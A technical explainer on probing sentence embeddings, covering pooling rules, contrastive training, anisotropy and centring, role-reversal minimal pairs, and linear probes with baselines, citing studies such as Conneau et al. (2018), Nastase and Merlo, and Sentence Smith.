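# Probing sentence embeddings: vector arithmetic, semantic continuity and role information

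## Sentence embeddings and what is claimed about their geometry

A sentence embedding is a single vector that a model computes for a whole sentence, with the same number of entries whether the sentence has three words or forty. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys open models whose vectors have between 312 and 4,096 entries.

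Once sentences are points in one space, comparing them is cheap. A search engine can compute vectors for its documents in advance, compute one more for each incoming query, and return the documents whose vectors lie nearest. The same arithmetic groups news stories about one event, flags duplicate questions on a forum, and finds passages for a chatbot to draw on before it answers (retrieval-augmented generation). The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

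$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths.

Search only requires that the embedding space produce a good ranking. Stronger claims about its geometry need separate evidence, and what counts as evidence depends on how the sentence vector was produced.

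### From tokens to one vector

Most current embedding models are transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. A transformer splits the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and revises those vectors layer by layer. It does this using attention, which mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector. By the last layer, "bank" in a sentence about rivers has a different vector from "bank" in a sentence about loans.

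Pooling is the rule that turns the many token vectors into one sentence vector. Zhang and colleagues write the common rules as a single weighted sum:

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the final vector of token $i$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. Mean pooling sets every weight to $1/n$. First-token pooling puts all the weight on a special marker that BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and its relatives place at the start of each input. Last-token pooling puts all the weight on the final token. That is the usual choice for models of the GPT kind, where information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so that only the final token's vector can reflect the whole sentence.

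Pooling always yields a vector, but nothing guarantees that cosines between such vectors track meaning. Contrastive training is the usual remedy. Developers collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer or a title and its article, and adjust the network so that partners move closer and unrelated texts move apart. The standard loss, InfoNCE, is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s(x,y^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,y^+)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{s(x,y_i^-)/\tau}}$$

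Here $x$ is the embedding of a text, $y^+$ that of its partner, and the $y_i^-$ those of $N$ unrelated texts. The similarity $s$ is normally the cosine, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how much weight the loss gives to the $y_i^-$ most similar to $x$. The loss falls as $x$ becomes more similar to $y^+$ than to the $y_i^-$. It contains no term for tense, negation or who acted on whom, and any meaning in directions or midpoints is a by-product of training. If the training data seldom pair a sentence with a version that uses the same words in swapped roles, the loss puts little pressure on the network to separate their embeddings.

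### Embedding models and language models

The term "sentence embedding" therefore has two meanings. It can mean the output of a dedicated embedding model, which its developers have tuned so that cosine similarity reflects how related two sentences are. It can also mean a single token's vector, or an average of token vectors, taken from the internal states of a language model that was trained to predict words and not to make these vectors comparable by cosine.

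*Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information is lost by averaging token vectors, comparing networks before and after contrastive tuning. Mean pooling keeps the centre of a sentence's cloud of token vectors and discards its spread, so two texts with differently shaped clouds can end up with nearly the same embedding. The paper scores this loss as $(1-d_\mu)\,d_\Sigma$, where $d_\mu$ is the distance between the two averages and $d_\Sigma$ the distance between the two spreads, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score is high only when the averages are close and the spreads are far apart.

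Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, plain BERT averaged 0.396, while E5 and GTE, two embedding models built on BERT, averaged 0.029 and 0.018. Tuning does not always lower the average. MiniLM, a smaller network, rose from 0.242 to 0.313 when tuned into all-MiniLM-L12-v2. A result about raw BERT averages is therefore weak evidence about an embedding model, even one built on BERT.

### Three claims about the space

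**A fixed offset corresponds to a fixed change of meaning.** An offset is the difference between the embeddings of two sentences. Take "The nurse opens the window" and "The nurse opened the window". On this claim, subtracting the first embedding from the second leaves a vector for past tense, and adding that vector to any other present-tense sentence lands near its past-tense version. Writing $e(s)$ for the embedding of sentence $s$ and $T(s)$ for the changed sentence, one vector $d$ must satisfy

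$$e(T(s))\approx e(s)+d\quad\text{for every } s$$

The idea comes from word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The claim is demanding because it must hold for every $s$. Any two vectors have a difference, so a single pair is not evidence for it.

**Semantic continuity** is the claim that meaning changes gradually as one moves through the embedding space. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, trace it to an assumption of smoothness, under which similar sentences lie close together and sentences that lie close together are similar. Two versions of a funding notice in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) could test the claim. They are long sentences that differ only in that one says "additional funding may be available" and the other "additional funding may very well be available". If the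 claim holds, their embeddings should be close together, and a point between them should express an intermediate likelihood.

In SONAR, a sentence embedding model from Meta, the two sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.96. One of them and its negation have a similarity of 0.98, so reversing the meaning moved the vector less than barely changing it did. This is only one example, and the sentence is long, so a few altered words have little weight. But it shows that a high cosine similarity does not guarantee similar meaning.

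**The vector encodes who did what to whom.** "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer" use the same words but describe opposite events. They differ in their thematic roles, the parts that participants play in an event. Here the agent is the one who saves and the patient is the one saved. Word order alone does not determine these roles, since in "The author was saved by the lawyer" the author comes first but the lawyer is still the agent.

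The two kinds of model seem to differ here. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, examined four language models trained only on word prediction. In all four, the role-reversed sentence lay closer to the original than the passive paraphrase did, while human raters judged the paraphrase closer. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, tested 29 dedicated embedding models with automatically altered sentences. A sentence with two elements swapped scored at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase in 20.84% of cases, so the paraphrase scored closer about four times in five. Because the studies used different sentences and paraphrases, the gap between their results does not measure the effect of contrastive training, but it is a good reason not to cite either result for both kinds of model.

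### Sums of concept vectors and the binding problem

Behind much of this work stands the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give it, a representation $h$ is the sum of one vector for each concept present:

$$h=c_1+c_2+\dots+c_n$$

In their example, "dogs" has the vector [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" has [0.6, 1.8], so "dogs jump" has [2.6, 1.5].

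If the hypothesis held exactly, the claim about offsets would follow. Changing the tense would replace the term $c_{\text{present}}$ with $c_{\text{past}}$ and leave the other terms unchanged, so the embedding would change by $c_{\text{past}}-c_{\text{present}}$ in every sentence. A weighted version, $h\approx\sum_i\alpha_i\phi_i$, where $\phi_i$ is the direction for a concept and $\alpha_i$ its strength, also allows gradual change, because the strengths can vary continuously.

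This is true of real networks to a degree. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the claim, that linear directions best describe every concept, from a weak version, that only some concepts have such directions. They find support for the weak version and many counterexamples to the strong one, including features that interact nonlinearly.

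A plain sum of word vectors loses information about roles, because addition ignores order. If "dogs" has the vector given above, "cats" is [1.5, 0.4] and "chase" is [0.5, 1.0], then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both sum to [4.0, 1.1]. Since the sums are identical, no later processing of them can recover the difference. This is an instance of the binding problem, which is the problem of how a vector can represent which items belong together, or which item fills which position.

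The failure is easy to observe in older systems. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, averaged fixed word vectors and tried to predict properties of the sentence from the average. This worked well for the tense of the main verb and for whether its subject was singular or plural, but it did no better than chance at detecting two swapped neighbouring words or two clauses in inverted order.

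An average can preserve roles only if something marks them before the vectors are summed. In a transformer, the token vectors already depend on context, so "cats" as the chaser can contribute a different vector from "cats" as the chased. One way to mark roles is to have a separate concept for each combination of word and role, such as cats-as-subject. McCoy and colleagues think this unlikely because it would take too many vectors (30,000 for 10,000 words in three roles), and learning one would not help the network learn the others. They favour tensor product representations, which multiply each word's vector by a vector for its role and add the products.

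### Decodable, visible in distances, used

Whether an embedding "contains" some property is really three questions. Is the property decodable? Is it visible in distances? Does the model use it?

A probe tests whether a property of a sentence is decodable from its embedding. It is a small model, often just a weighted sum of the coordinates, trained on frozen embeddings to predict that property. Suppose the embeddings of several thousand sentences are labeled "past" or "present". If a probe trained on some of them labels the rest correctly, tense is decodable from the embedding.

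A probe may be able to decode a property that barely affects the distances between embeddings. For example, two vectors of length 1 that are identical except in one coordinate, which is 0.1 in the first and −0.1 in the second, have a cosine similarity of 0.98. A probe that uses only the sign of that coordinate tells them apart every time, but a search engine that ranks by cosine, which depends on every coordinate, would treat them as near-duplicates.

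Nastase and Merlo found a mismatch between how close two vectors are and how similar their probing scores are. They made two vectors for the same sentence, one by mean pooling and one from the first-token marker, and ran linear probes on both across 216 language tasks. In Electra and DeBERTa, the two vectors were almost perpendicular, yet their probing scores were close. In RoBERTa, the two vectors nearly coincided, but their scores differed widely. For Electra, a small network trained to detect phrase structure in one kind of vector also worked on the other, which suggests that the two share some informative directions even though they differ overall. The study compared two encodings of the same sentence in models without contrastive tuning, so it does not establish that distances between different sentences in a tuned model are uninformative.

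Results are also mixed for CLIP, OpenAI's model that embeds images and captions in a shared space. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports that linear probes can recover which features belong to the same object when they work only within images or only within text, but that this binding fails when CLIP has to match an image to a caption.

Probes and distances cannot show whether a model uses a property. Barez and colleagues point out that a representation may carry leftover information that no later computation uses. Testing for use requires an intervention, which means editing a representation to see whether the model's output changes. One common intervention is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on one input and saves all or part of an internal vector, then runs the model on a second input and overwrites the same spot with the saved values. If the output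 shifts towards the output for the first input, the patched values carried information that the model uses.

*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) first tests whether a probe can predict roles from a language model's activations. The test uses only pairs of concepts absent from the probe's training data, so the probe cannot succeed by memorising words. In a separate intervention, the paper subtracts the average activation for patients from the average for agents and shifts activations along the resulting direction.

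McCoy and colleagues report changing a network's behaviour by editing its representation of a sentence. They altered the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that "clever" modified the object instead of the subject. The network then behaved as if it had received "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

A dedicated embedding model outputs the vector as its end product, so no later layer uses it. Testing whether information in the vector is used therefore requires choosing an external system that takes the vector as input, such as a similarity ranking, a classifier, or a decoder that turns vectors back into text, as SONAR's does. The answer can differ between these systems. For example, a decoder may depend on a coordinate that barely affects a ranking by cosine similarity.

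## Choosing the vector, the distance measure and the test sentences

Before training a probe, a researcher has to choose a vector to represent each sentence, a measure of distance between vectors, and the sentences to compare. A poor choice can produce effects unrelated to meaning or hide effects that reflect it.

### Which vector to take

Choosing the vector is easy with a dedicated embedding model, because its developers tuned it under one pooling rule and a test should use the same rule. The best rule can differ between training methods. *Text2Token* (2025) presents a method for turning language models into embedding models that worked better with last-token pooling, while an earlier method, LLM2Vec, suited mean pooling.

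A plain language model has no designated sentence vector. In BERT-style models, every token can draw on the whole sentence, so the candidates include the average of the token vectors, the vector of the opening marker [CLS] and even that of an arbitrary word. In GPT-style models, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the candidates are the average and the vector of the last token, which is the full stop if the sentence ends with one.

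No rule for choosing the vector works best in every case. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) reports that the quality of last-token vectors falls sharply as the input grows longer, while the quality of averaged vectors falls less. In *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings via Prompt Engineering* (2025), appending a special end-of-sequence token and taking its vector did consistently worse than using the ordinary last token when the model had no further training. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) also tries max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each coordinate across all tokens. The last token worked best for detecting environmental content, and max pooling worked best for social and governance content. It is worth trying at least two rules to see whether a finding holds under both.

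The test sentences should all have the same punctuation. If some end in a full stop and others do not, their last-token vectors may differ for that reason alone. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that in four language models a few coordinates take unusual values on full stops and on the first token of the input. In most layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine between the vectors of two first tokens was above 0.99, whatever the texts were about.

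The choice of layer also matters, because a language model's final layer serves to predict the next word and often isn't the best one for capturing meaning. It is less clear which earlier layer to use. *Layer by Layer* (2025) found that some intermediate layer beat the final one on nearly every task in a standard embedding benchmark, by 2 to 16% on average, and that the best layer was often near the middle. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) instead found that performance dipped at middle depth on most kinds of task and peaked in the last few layers, though not reliably in the very last. In *ReverseEOL* (2026), which prompts language models for embeddings without training them, the second-to-last layer was the best or close to it in three models of about 7 billion parameters.

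A model with 32 layers and three pooling rules gives 96 candidate vectors for each sentence, and the best of them will look good partly by luck. The researcher should choose the vector using one set of sentences and report results on another.

### Vectors in a narrow cone

Cosine similarity would be easy to interpret if unrelated sentences scored about 0. In a space with no preferred direction they would. The cosine of two random vectors in $d$ dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.25 in 16 dimensions and about 0.04 in 768. The averages in transformers are far too high to fit that pattern, as *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) shows. Their vectors crowd into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. The usual measure of it is the average cosine over $n$ random pairs:

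$$\hat{A}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(x_i,y_i)$$

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) uses the average cosine between random words as a baseline and subtracts it from other similarities. If this average is 0.99, a cosine of 0.95 between two uses of the same word is low, because the two uses are less alike than two random words are on average.

The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) show how the crowding arises. Their dot product is 100 and each has a squared length of 101, so their cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. The large first coordinate, which they share, outweighs the two coordinates in which they differ. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0.5, 0.5), leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), whose cosine is −1.

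However, the −1 is also an artefact, because subtracting the mean of any two different vectors from each of them leaves them pointing in exactly opposite directions. The mean therefore has to come from a large separate sample. If that sample had the mean (10, 0, 0), the two vectors would become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.

Dedicated embedding models also have a shared mean, though its size varies a lot. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, estimated it for 38 models from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. Nearly all the models they checked output vectors of length 1. For such vectors the expected cosine of two independently drawn sentences is the squared length of the mean vector $\mu$:

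$$\mathbb{E}[e\cdot e']=\mathbb{E}[e]\cdot\mathbb{E}[e']=\|\mu\|^2$$

The length of $\mu$ ranged from 0.19 in all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to 0.86 in e5-small, so the average cosine between random pairs should be about 0.04 in all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and 0.74 in e5-small. A cosine of 0.75 is therefore close to chance in e5-small, though it would be a strong match in all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

### Centring and standardisation

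Centring replaces each vector $x$ with $x-\mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean vector of a sample of sentences. It assumes that whatever the sentences share is uninformative, and that the sample resembles the test sentences in everything except the property under test. If the sample contained only past-tense sentences, centring would subtract whatever past tense contributes to all of them. For models that take an instruction, the sample should also use the same one as the test. In an E5 model, Ren and colleagues found a cosine of only 0.868 between the mean with a classification instruction and the mean without any. Language made less difference, with a cosine of 0.973 between the English mean and a mean over ten languages.

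Centring does not affect offsets, since $(x-\mu)-(y-\mu)=x-y$. Straight-line distances stay the same as well. Only angles from the origin change.

Standardisation goes one step further and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Standardising the coordinates helps when one varies so widely that it dominates the cosine even after centring. Suppose the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 20 and the other two have 1. The centred vectors (20, 1, 0) and (−20, 1, 0) have the same second coordinate, yet their cosine is −0.995. Standardised, they become (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), with a cosine of 0. This assumes that a coordinate's spread is unrelated to its importance. Where that is false, standardisation shrinks useful differences and magnifies noise.

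Timkey and van Schijndel found extreme cases of such dominance. In the final layer of XLNet, a language model from 2019, one coordinate averaged 180 while the rest averaged about −0.08. When they removed a single coordinate from that layer, the new cosines explained under 3% of the variance in the old ones. Yet setting the dominant coordinates of XLNet and GPT-2 to zero barely changed the models' word predictions.

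They then tested the remedies against human ratings of word similarity, and standardisation was the most reliable. Centring alone failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates vary too much. After correction, late layers matched the human ratings about as well as middle layers, so an apparent decline in late layers may be caused by the distance measure.

That evidence concerns word meanings in older language models, and the case for correcting current embedding models is weaker. When Ren and colleagues removed the mean direction, classification clearly improved in 29 of 38 models and clearly worsened in none. But they had deliberately added models with a large mean to the sample, and the average gain in the five models they studied more closely was below one percentage point. Full whitening, which equalises the spread in all directions and not only along the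 coordinate axes, lowered the scores of all five by 0.64 to 5.18 points. They did not test per-coordinate standardisation, but the whitening result is a reason to report raw cosines next to corrected ones.

### Perpendicular vectors that hold the same information

Nastase and Merlo found the mismatch between cosine similarity and probing scores in four encoders of the BERT family (multilingual BERT, XLM-RoBERTa, DeBERTa-v3 and Electra). For each sentence, they took the average of the token vectors, the [CLS] vector and the vector of a random token. If cosine similarity reflected what vectors encode, the average and [CLS] vectors should be close together and the random token's vector further away.

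In sentences from six languages, the average lay very close to the random token in every model. The [CLS] vector was far from both, except in XLM-RoBERTa. The 216 probing tasks came from FlashHolmes, a benchmark of morphology, syntax, semantics, discourse and reasoning. These are the mean scores in the first two areas:

| Model | Average vs [CLS] by cosine | Morphology: average / [CLS] / random token | Syntax: average / [CLS] |
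|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | dissimilar | 0.706 / 0.698 / 0.559 | 0.752 / 0.705 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | very close | 0.667 / 0.339 / 0.521 | 0.723 / 0.435 |
| DeBERTa | almost perpendicular | 0.871 / 0.740 / 0.652 | 0.795 / 0.622 |
| Electra | almost perpendicular | 0.904 / 0.878 / 0.696 | 0.819 / 0.774 |

Electra is the clearest case, because its random token lies close to the average but scores far worse than the [CLS] vector, which is almost perpendicular to the average. DeBERTa is weaker evidence than the paper's summary suggests, because its two vectors differ by 13 points in morphology and 17 in syntax.

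XLM-RoBERTa's results are harder to interpret. Many of its [CLS] scores are about 0.33, which is the class-averaged F1 score of a probe that gives the same answer to every item in a balanced two-way task. But the same vectors scored 0.771 on telling singular from plural subjects, compared with 0.813 for the average. Some of the low scores may therefore come from probes that failed to learn rather than from missing information. The discourse results provide little evidence either way, because all three vectors had identical scores to three decimals on 10 of the 13 tasks. The choice of sentence vector probably did not affect the probe's input on those tasks.

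Two kinds of vector could also get equal scores while encoding different cues, so Nastase and Merlo tested their phrase-structure network on kinds of vector it had not been trained on. They used 4,004 artificial English sentences with 14 phrase patterns, each made of a noun phrase, up to two prepositional phrases and a verb phrase, in the singular or plural. The network compressed a sentence's 768-number vector to five numbers and used them to choose, from eight other sentences, the only one with the same pattern.

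A network trained on Electra's averages scored 0.999 on its [CLS] vectors, and one trained on the [CLS] vectors scored 0.971 on the averages. The corresponding scores for BERT were 1.000 and 0.910. DeBERTa reached only 0.325 even when the training and test vectors were both averages, so testing across vector types is uninformative for that model.

One network can work on two nearly perpendicular kinds of vector if both encode the relevant information in the same way. Suppose a sentence has the average vector (10, 0, 1) and the [CLS] vector (0, 10, 1), and the third coordinate encodes grammatical number. The cosine is 1/101, about 0.01, but a probe that uses only the third coordinate gives the same answer for both. If the first two coordinates are the same for every sentence, centring each kind of vector on its own mean leaves only the third coordinate, and the cosine becomes 1. Nastase and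 Merlo report no such centring, so part of the gap they measured may be a difference between the two means.

A low raw cosine between two encodings is thus poor evidence that they hold different information, at least in encoders not tuned for similarity.

For models that are tuned for it, a result on negation covers some of the ground. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested eight dedicated embedding models on a task with three candidate sentences that mix negations and antonyms, only one of which is a true paraphrase. Plain cosine picked the right one 59% of the time on average, where guessing gives 33%. Cao then gave each coordinate $k$ its own weight,

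$$w_k\propto e^{a\bar{v}_k}$$

where $\bar{v}_k$ is how much more the coordinate contributes, on average, to the cosine with the paraphrase than to the cosine with the negated sentence, and $a$ sets how strongly to favour such coordinates. With weights from 200 training examples, accuracy rose to 74%. The vectors therefore held information about negation that equal weighting obscured. Some of the gain was specific to that task, since weights learned from simpler negations added only 2.4 points.

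### Minimal pairs and word overlap

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in only one respect, such as "The nurse opens the window" and "The nurse opened the window". Topic, participants and length stay fixed, so any difference between the embeddings comes from the edit. But the pair provides no scale for judging that difference, so a cosine of 0.97 between the two embeddings might be high or low for that model.

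Zhu, Li and de Melo (2018), in *Exploring Semantic Properties of Sentence Embeddings*, added a third sentence, which gives a second distance to compare the first against. Each of their triplets contains an original sentence, a version with the same meaning, and a foil that looks like the original but means something else. The model should place the same-meaning version closer to the original than the foil. For "Lilly loves Imogen", the same-meaning version is the passive "Imogen is loved by Lilly" and the foil is "Imogen loves Lilly". The five embedding methods they tried are all now old, and none got more than 4.71% of these triplets right.

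Word overlap accounts for much of that failure. A simple measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity of the two sentences' word sets $A$ and $B$:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

"Lilly loves Imogen" and its reversal have an overlap of 1. The passive changes "loves" to "loved" and adds "is" and "by", so its overlap with the original is only 2/6, or 0.33. A method that only counted shared words would choose the reversal every time. An embedding that fails on such a triplet may still contain role information, because the shared vocabulary can outweigh it.

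Comparing the original and the reversal with the passive removes this imbalance, since the two active sentences contain exactly the same words. In Zhu and colleagues' averages for SkipThought, a recurrent network, the original had a cosine of 0.956 with the reversal and only 0.834 with the passive, even though the passive is the one that keeps its meaning. Measured from the passive, the original was slightly closer than the reversal, at 0.834 against 0.823.

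Foils can also be too easy. In another of their tests, the foil was a scrambled sentence, such as "concrete and is holding a blue ball a dog is running on". SkipThought got 99.84% of those triplets right, but only 4.71% of the role reversals. A model can detect a scrambled sentence without encoding who did what to whom. Foils should be grammatical, and every score should be reported with a word-counting baseline.

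### Editing the meaning instead of the words

Zhu and colleagues altered sentences with templates, which limited the sentences they could use. Li and colleagues' system, Sentence Smith, instead edits a representation of the sentence's meaning. A parser first converts the sentence into an Abstract Meaning Representation, a graph whose nodes stand for concepts and whose links stand for relations such as agent and patient. A rule then changes the graph, for example by swapping the snake and the tiger in the graph for "The snake bites the tiger". A generator turns the new graph back into a sentence, here "The tiger bites the snake".

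As a final validity check, a separate model classifies whether the new sentence contradicts the original, and the main test keeps only sentences it labels as contradictions with more than 90% confidence. Two people who checked 200 results agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of cases. They also found 34 to 45% of the sentences less fluent than the originals.

Swaps were one of five edits. For each edit, this is how often the 29 embedding models placed the foil at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase:

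| Edit | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Replace a word with its antonym | 30.96% |
| Add a negation | 29.17% |
| Swap two elements | 20.84% |
| Remove a detail | 10.33% |
| Replace a word with a more general one (hypernym) | 8.69% |

The low rate for hypernyms is measured only on unusual foils. "The snake bites the tiger" implies "The animal bites the tiger", so the validity check would discard an ordinary hypernym edit like this one. The hypernym foils that remain are those that produce a contradiction, and they make up only 5 to 8% of the test.

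The rates also depend on the paraphrases, which Li and colleagues drew from two collections. The average word overlap between a sentence and its paraphrase was 0.90 in the first collection and 0.40 in the second, which ChatGPT wrote. LaBSE, a multilingual embedding model, chose correctly in 97% of triplets from the first collection and 55% from the second. The best model overall, sentence-t5-large, fell from 96% to 82%. The collections differ in other ways, but one would expect this drop if similarity depends heavily on shared words.

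Cao found a similar dependence with simple negations. Embedding models placed a sentence closer to its negation than to its paraphrase in about 23% of cases when people had rated the sentence and its paraphrase as nearly equivalent, and in 52% when people had rated them as only roughly equivalent. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the paraphrases used.

Sentence Smith's swap is also too broad for testing thematic roles, because it exchanges two random nodes, which need not be an agent and a patient. One swap turned "Jean-Marc Wenger, who lives in Klingau, found the gold" into "Jean-Marc Klonau a Wenger resident found gold", which garbles a name and leaves the finder as the agent. A test of roles needs sentences in which the agent and patient trade places and nothing else changes.

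## Training a probe for grammatical properties and controlling it

A probe can detect a property, such as the tense of the main verb, that barely affects the cosine between embeddings. But a high score is easy to get, and most of the effort goes into ruling out uninteresting explanations for it.

### The procedure

The researcher freezes the encoder, so that only the probe learns, and computes an embedding $x$ for each sentence. Each sentence also needs a label $y$, such as "past" or "present", which can come from the template that produced the sentence, a human annotator or a parser. A linear probe turns the embedding into a probability for each of $K$ classes:

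$$P(y=c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(w_c\cdot x+b_c)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(w_k\cdot x+b_k)}$$

Here $w_c$ is a vector of weights for class $c$ and $b_c$ is a constant. Training adjusts both to minimise the cross-entropy loss over $N$ training sentences:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{P(y_n\mid x_n)}$$

A sentence adds 0.11 to the sum if the probe gives its correct label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. With two classes, only the difference between the two weight vectors matters, so the probe is equivalent to one direction in the space and a threshold along it.

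The settings for training a probe can be simple. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) trains linear probes on 100,000 sentences per task for 15 passes through the data, keeps the version that does best on 10,000 validation sentences, and tests it on another 10,000.

The training and test sentences should not share main verbs. If "opened" occurs in both sets, a probe can learn that this particular word goes with the label "past" without learning anything general about tense. The two sets should not share templates either, because a probe can also rely on a recurring frame such as "Yesterday the … the …".

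In *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026) probed BERT's word vectors from five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* for categories such as time, space and causality. Only 25 words had the label "causality", and 17 of those were "for" or "therefore". Because the data were split at random, a probe could do well on that category by recognising those two words. As a control, they trained the same probe on random vectors, and accuracy fell from 94% to 47%. The drop shows that the probe needed information from BERT, but it does not show which information. Since random vectors do not identify words, the control cannot distinguish a probe that recognises "therefore" from one that detects causality.

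A better comparison is with a probe given the words without their context. How well it performs depends on the property. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), linear probes on fixed word vectors predicted a word's part of speech with 62.8% accuracy but explained only 3% of the variance in its depth in the parse tree.

### The standard task set

Conneau and colleagues published ten probing tasks in 2018 that are still in use. Each task has 100,000 sentences for training and 10,000 each for validation and testing, all taken from novels and 5 to 28 words long. In the tense and number tasks, no target word appears in more than one of these three sets.

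They tested three encoder designs, two recurrent and one convolutional, and trained each in seven ways: translating into French, German or Finnish, reproducing the input, writing out its parse tree, predicting the next sentence, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. An eighth version of each design had pretrained word vectors but random weights in the layers above them. A probe's accuracy on this version is the untrained-encoder baseline, which indicates how much the probe can extract from the architecture and the word vectors alone.

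The table gives accuracy in percent. Both encoder columns are for the recurrent network that takes the largest value of each coordinate across the sentence. The trained version learned to translate into French.

| What the probe predicts | Most common class | Averaged word vectors | Untrained encoder | Trained encoder | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length, in 6 bands | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 100 |
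| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 100 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 84.0 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
| Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 98.0 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
| Number of the subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
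| Number of the object | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
| Whether a noun or verb has been replaced | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 81.2 |
| Whether two clauses are in inverted order | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 85.0 |

The tense result shows why the baselines matter. An accuracy of 89.5% is well above 50%, but only 0.4 percentage points above the 89.1% that averaged word vectors reach. Conneau and colleagues found that in 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence. Holding out the main verbs does not remove that cue, because the other verbs still indicate the tense, but using templates with a single verb would.

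Training the encoder helped more with identifying the object's grammatical number, raising accuracy from 81.9% to 89.1%, but it did not help with spotting a replaced word. An untrained network still combines each word's vector with those of its neighbours, which helps explain how it can beat an average of word vectors, though Conneau and colleagues could not fully explain its success on that task.

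Some scores exceed the estimated ceiling because a parser supplied many of the labels. For tasks with parser labels, the ceiling is the share of labels that one of the researchers judged correct in a sample of 200. The encoder trained to write parse trees scored 95.1% on predicting whether the subject is singular or plural, where the ceiling was 88%, probably because it had learned the parser's mistakes.

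These scores come from a probe with a hidden layer, except in the 1,000-word task. A linear probe on the same trained encoder scored 6.0 points lower on tree depth and 3 to 4 points lower on replaced words and inverted clauses. On the other tasks, the gap was below 3 points. A linear probe could therefore recover most of the information that the larger probe found.

### Results for newer embedding models

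*Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* (Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher, 2026) repeated eight of the ten tasks with two contrastively trained models, SimCSE and all-mpnet-base-v2. Without the 1,000-word task, SimCSE averaged 64.5% and all-mpnet-base-v2 averaged 65.3%. Averages of GloVe vectors, which are fixed word vectors from 2014, scored 64.5%, the same as SimCSE.

Their version of SimCSE builds on RoBERTa, whose averaged token vectors scored 75.9%. The drop is uneven:

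| Task | Averaged RoBERTa | SimCSE |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 82.1 | 58.7 |
| Top-level phrases | 75.0 | 56.7 |
| Number of the subject | 86.5 | 81.6 |
| Tense | 87.6 | 86.8 |

One plausible explanation is that contrastive training brings together the embeddings of texts with similar meanings but different forms, which favors discarding form. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, since the two vectors may also differ in pooling. Both embedding models are several years old, and the study used a probe with 100 hidden units and no control task.

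Grammatical information remains in at least some parts of a network after contrastive training. In *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025) probed three embedding models for parts of speech and grammatical relations. In all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 0.89 accuracy, and a nonlinear probe did so with 0.94. The probes read individual token vectors before pooling, so the result does not show that the same information remains in the sentence embedding.

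*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma et al., 2025) also studies individual words, in Llama models that other researchers had converted into embedding models. Letting every token draw on the whole sentence made the vectors better at representing later words but worse at representing earlier ones. Further contrastive training largely restored the balance between the two. The tasks tested word meaning, such as whether a noun refers to something animate, so the benefit may not extend to sentence length or tree depth.

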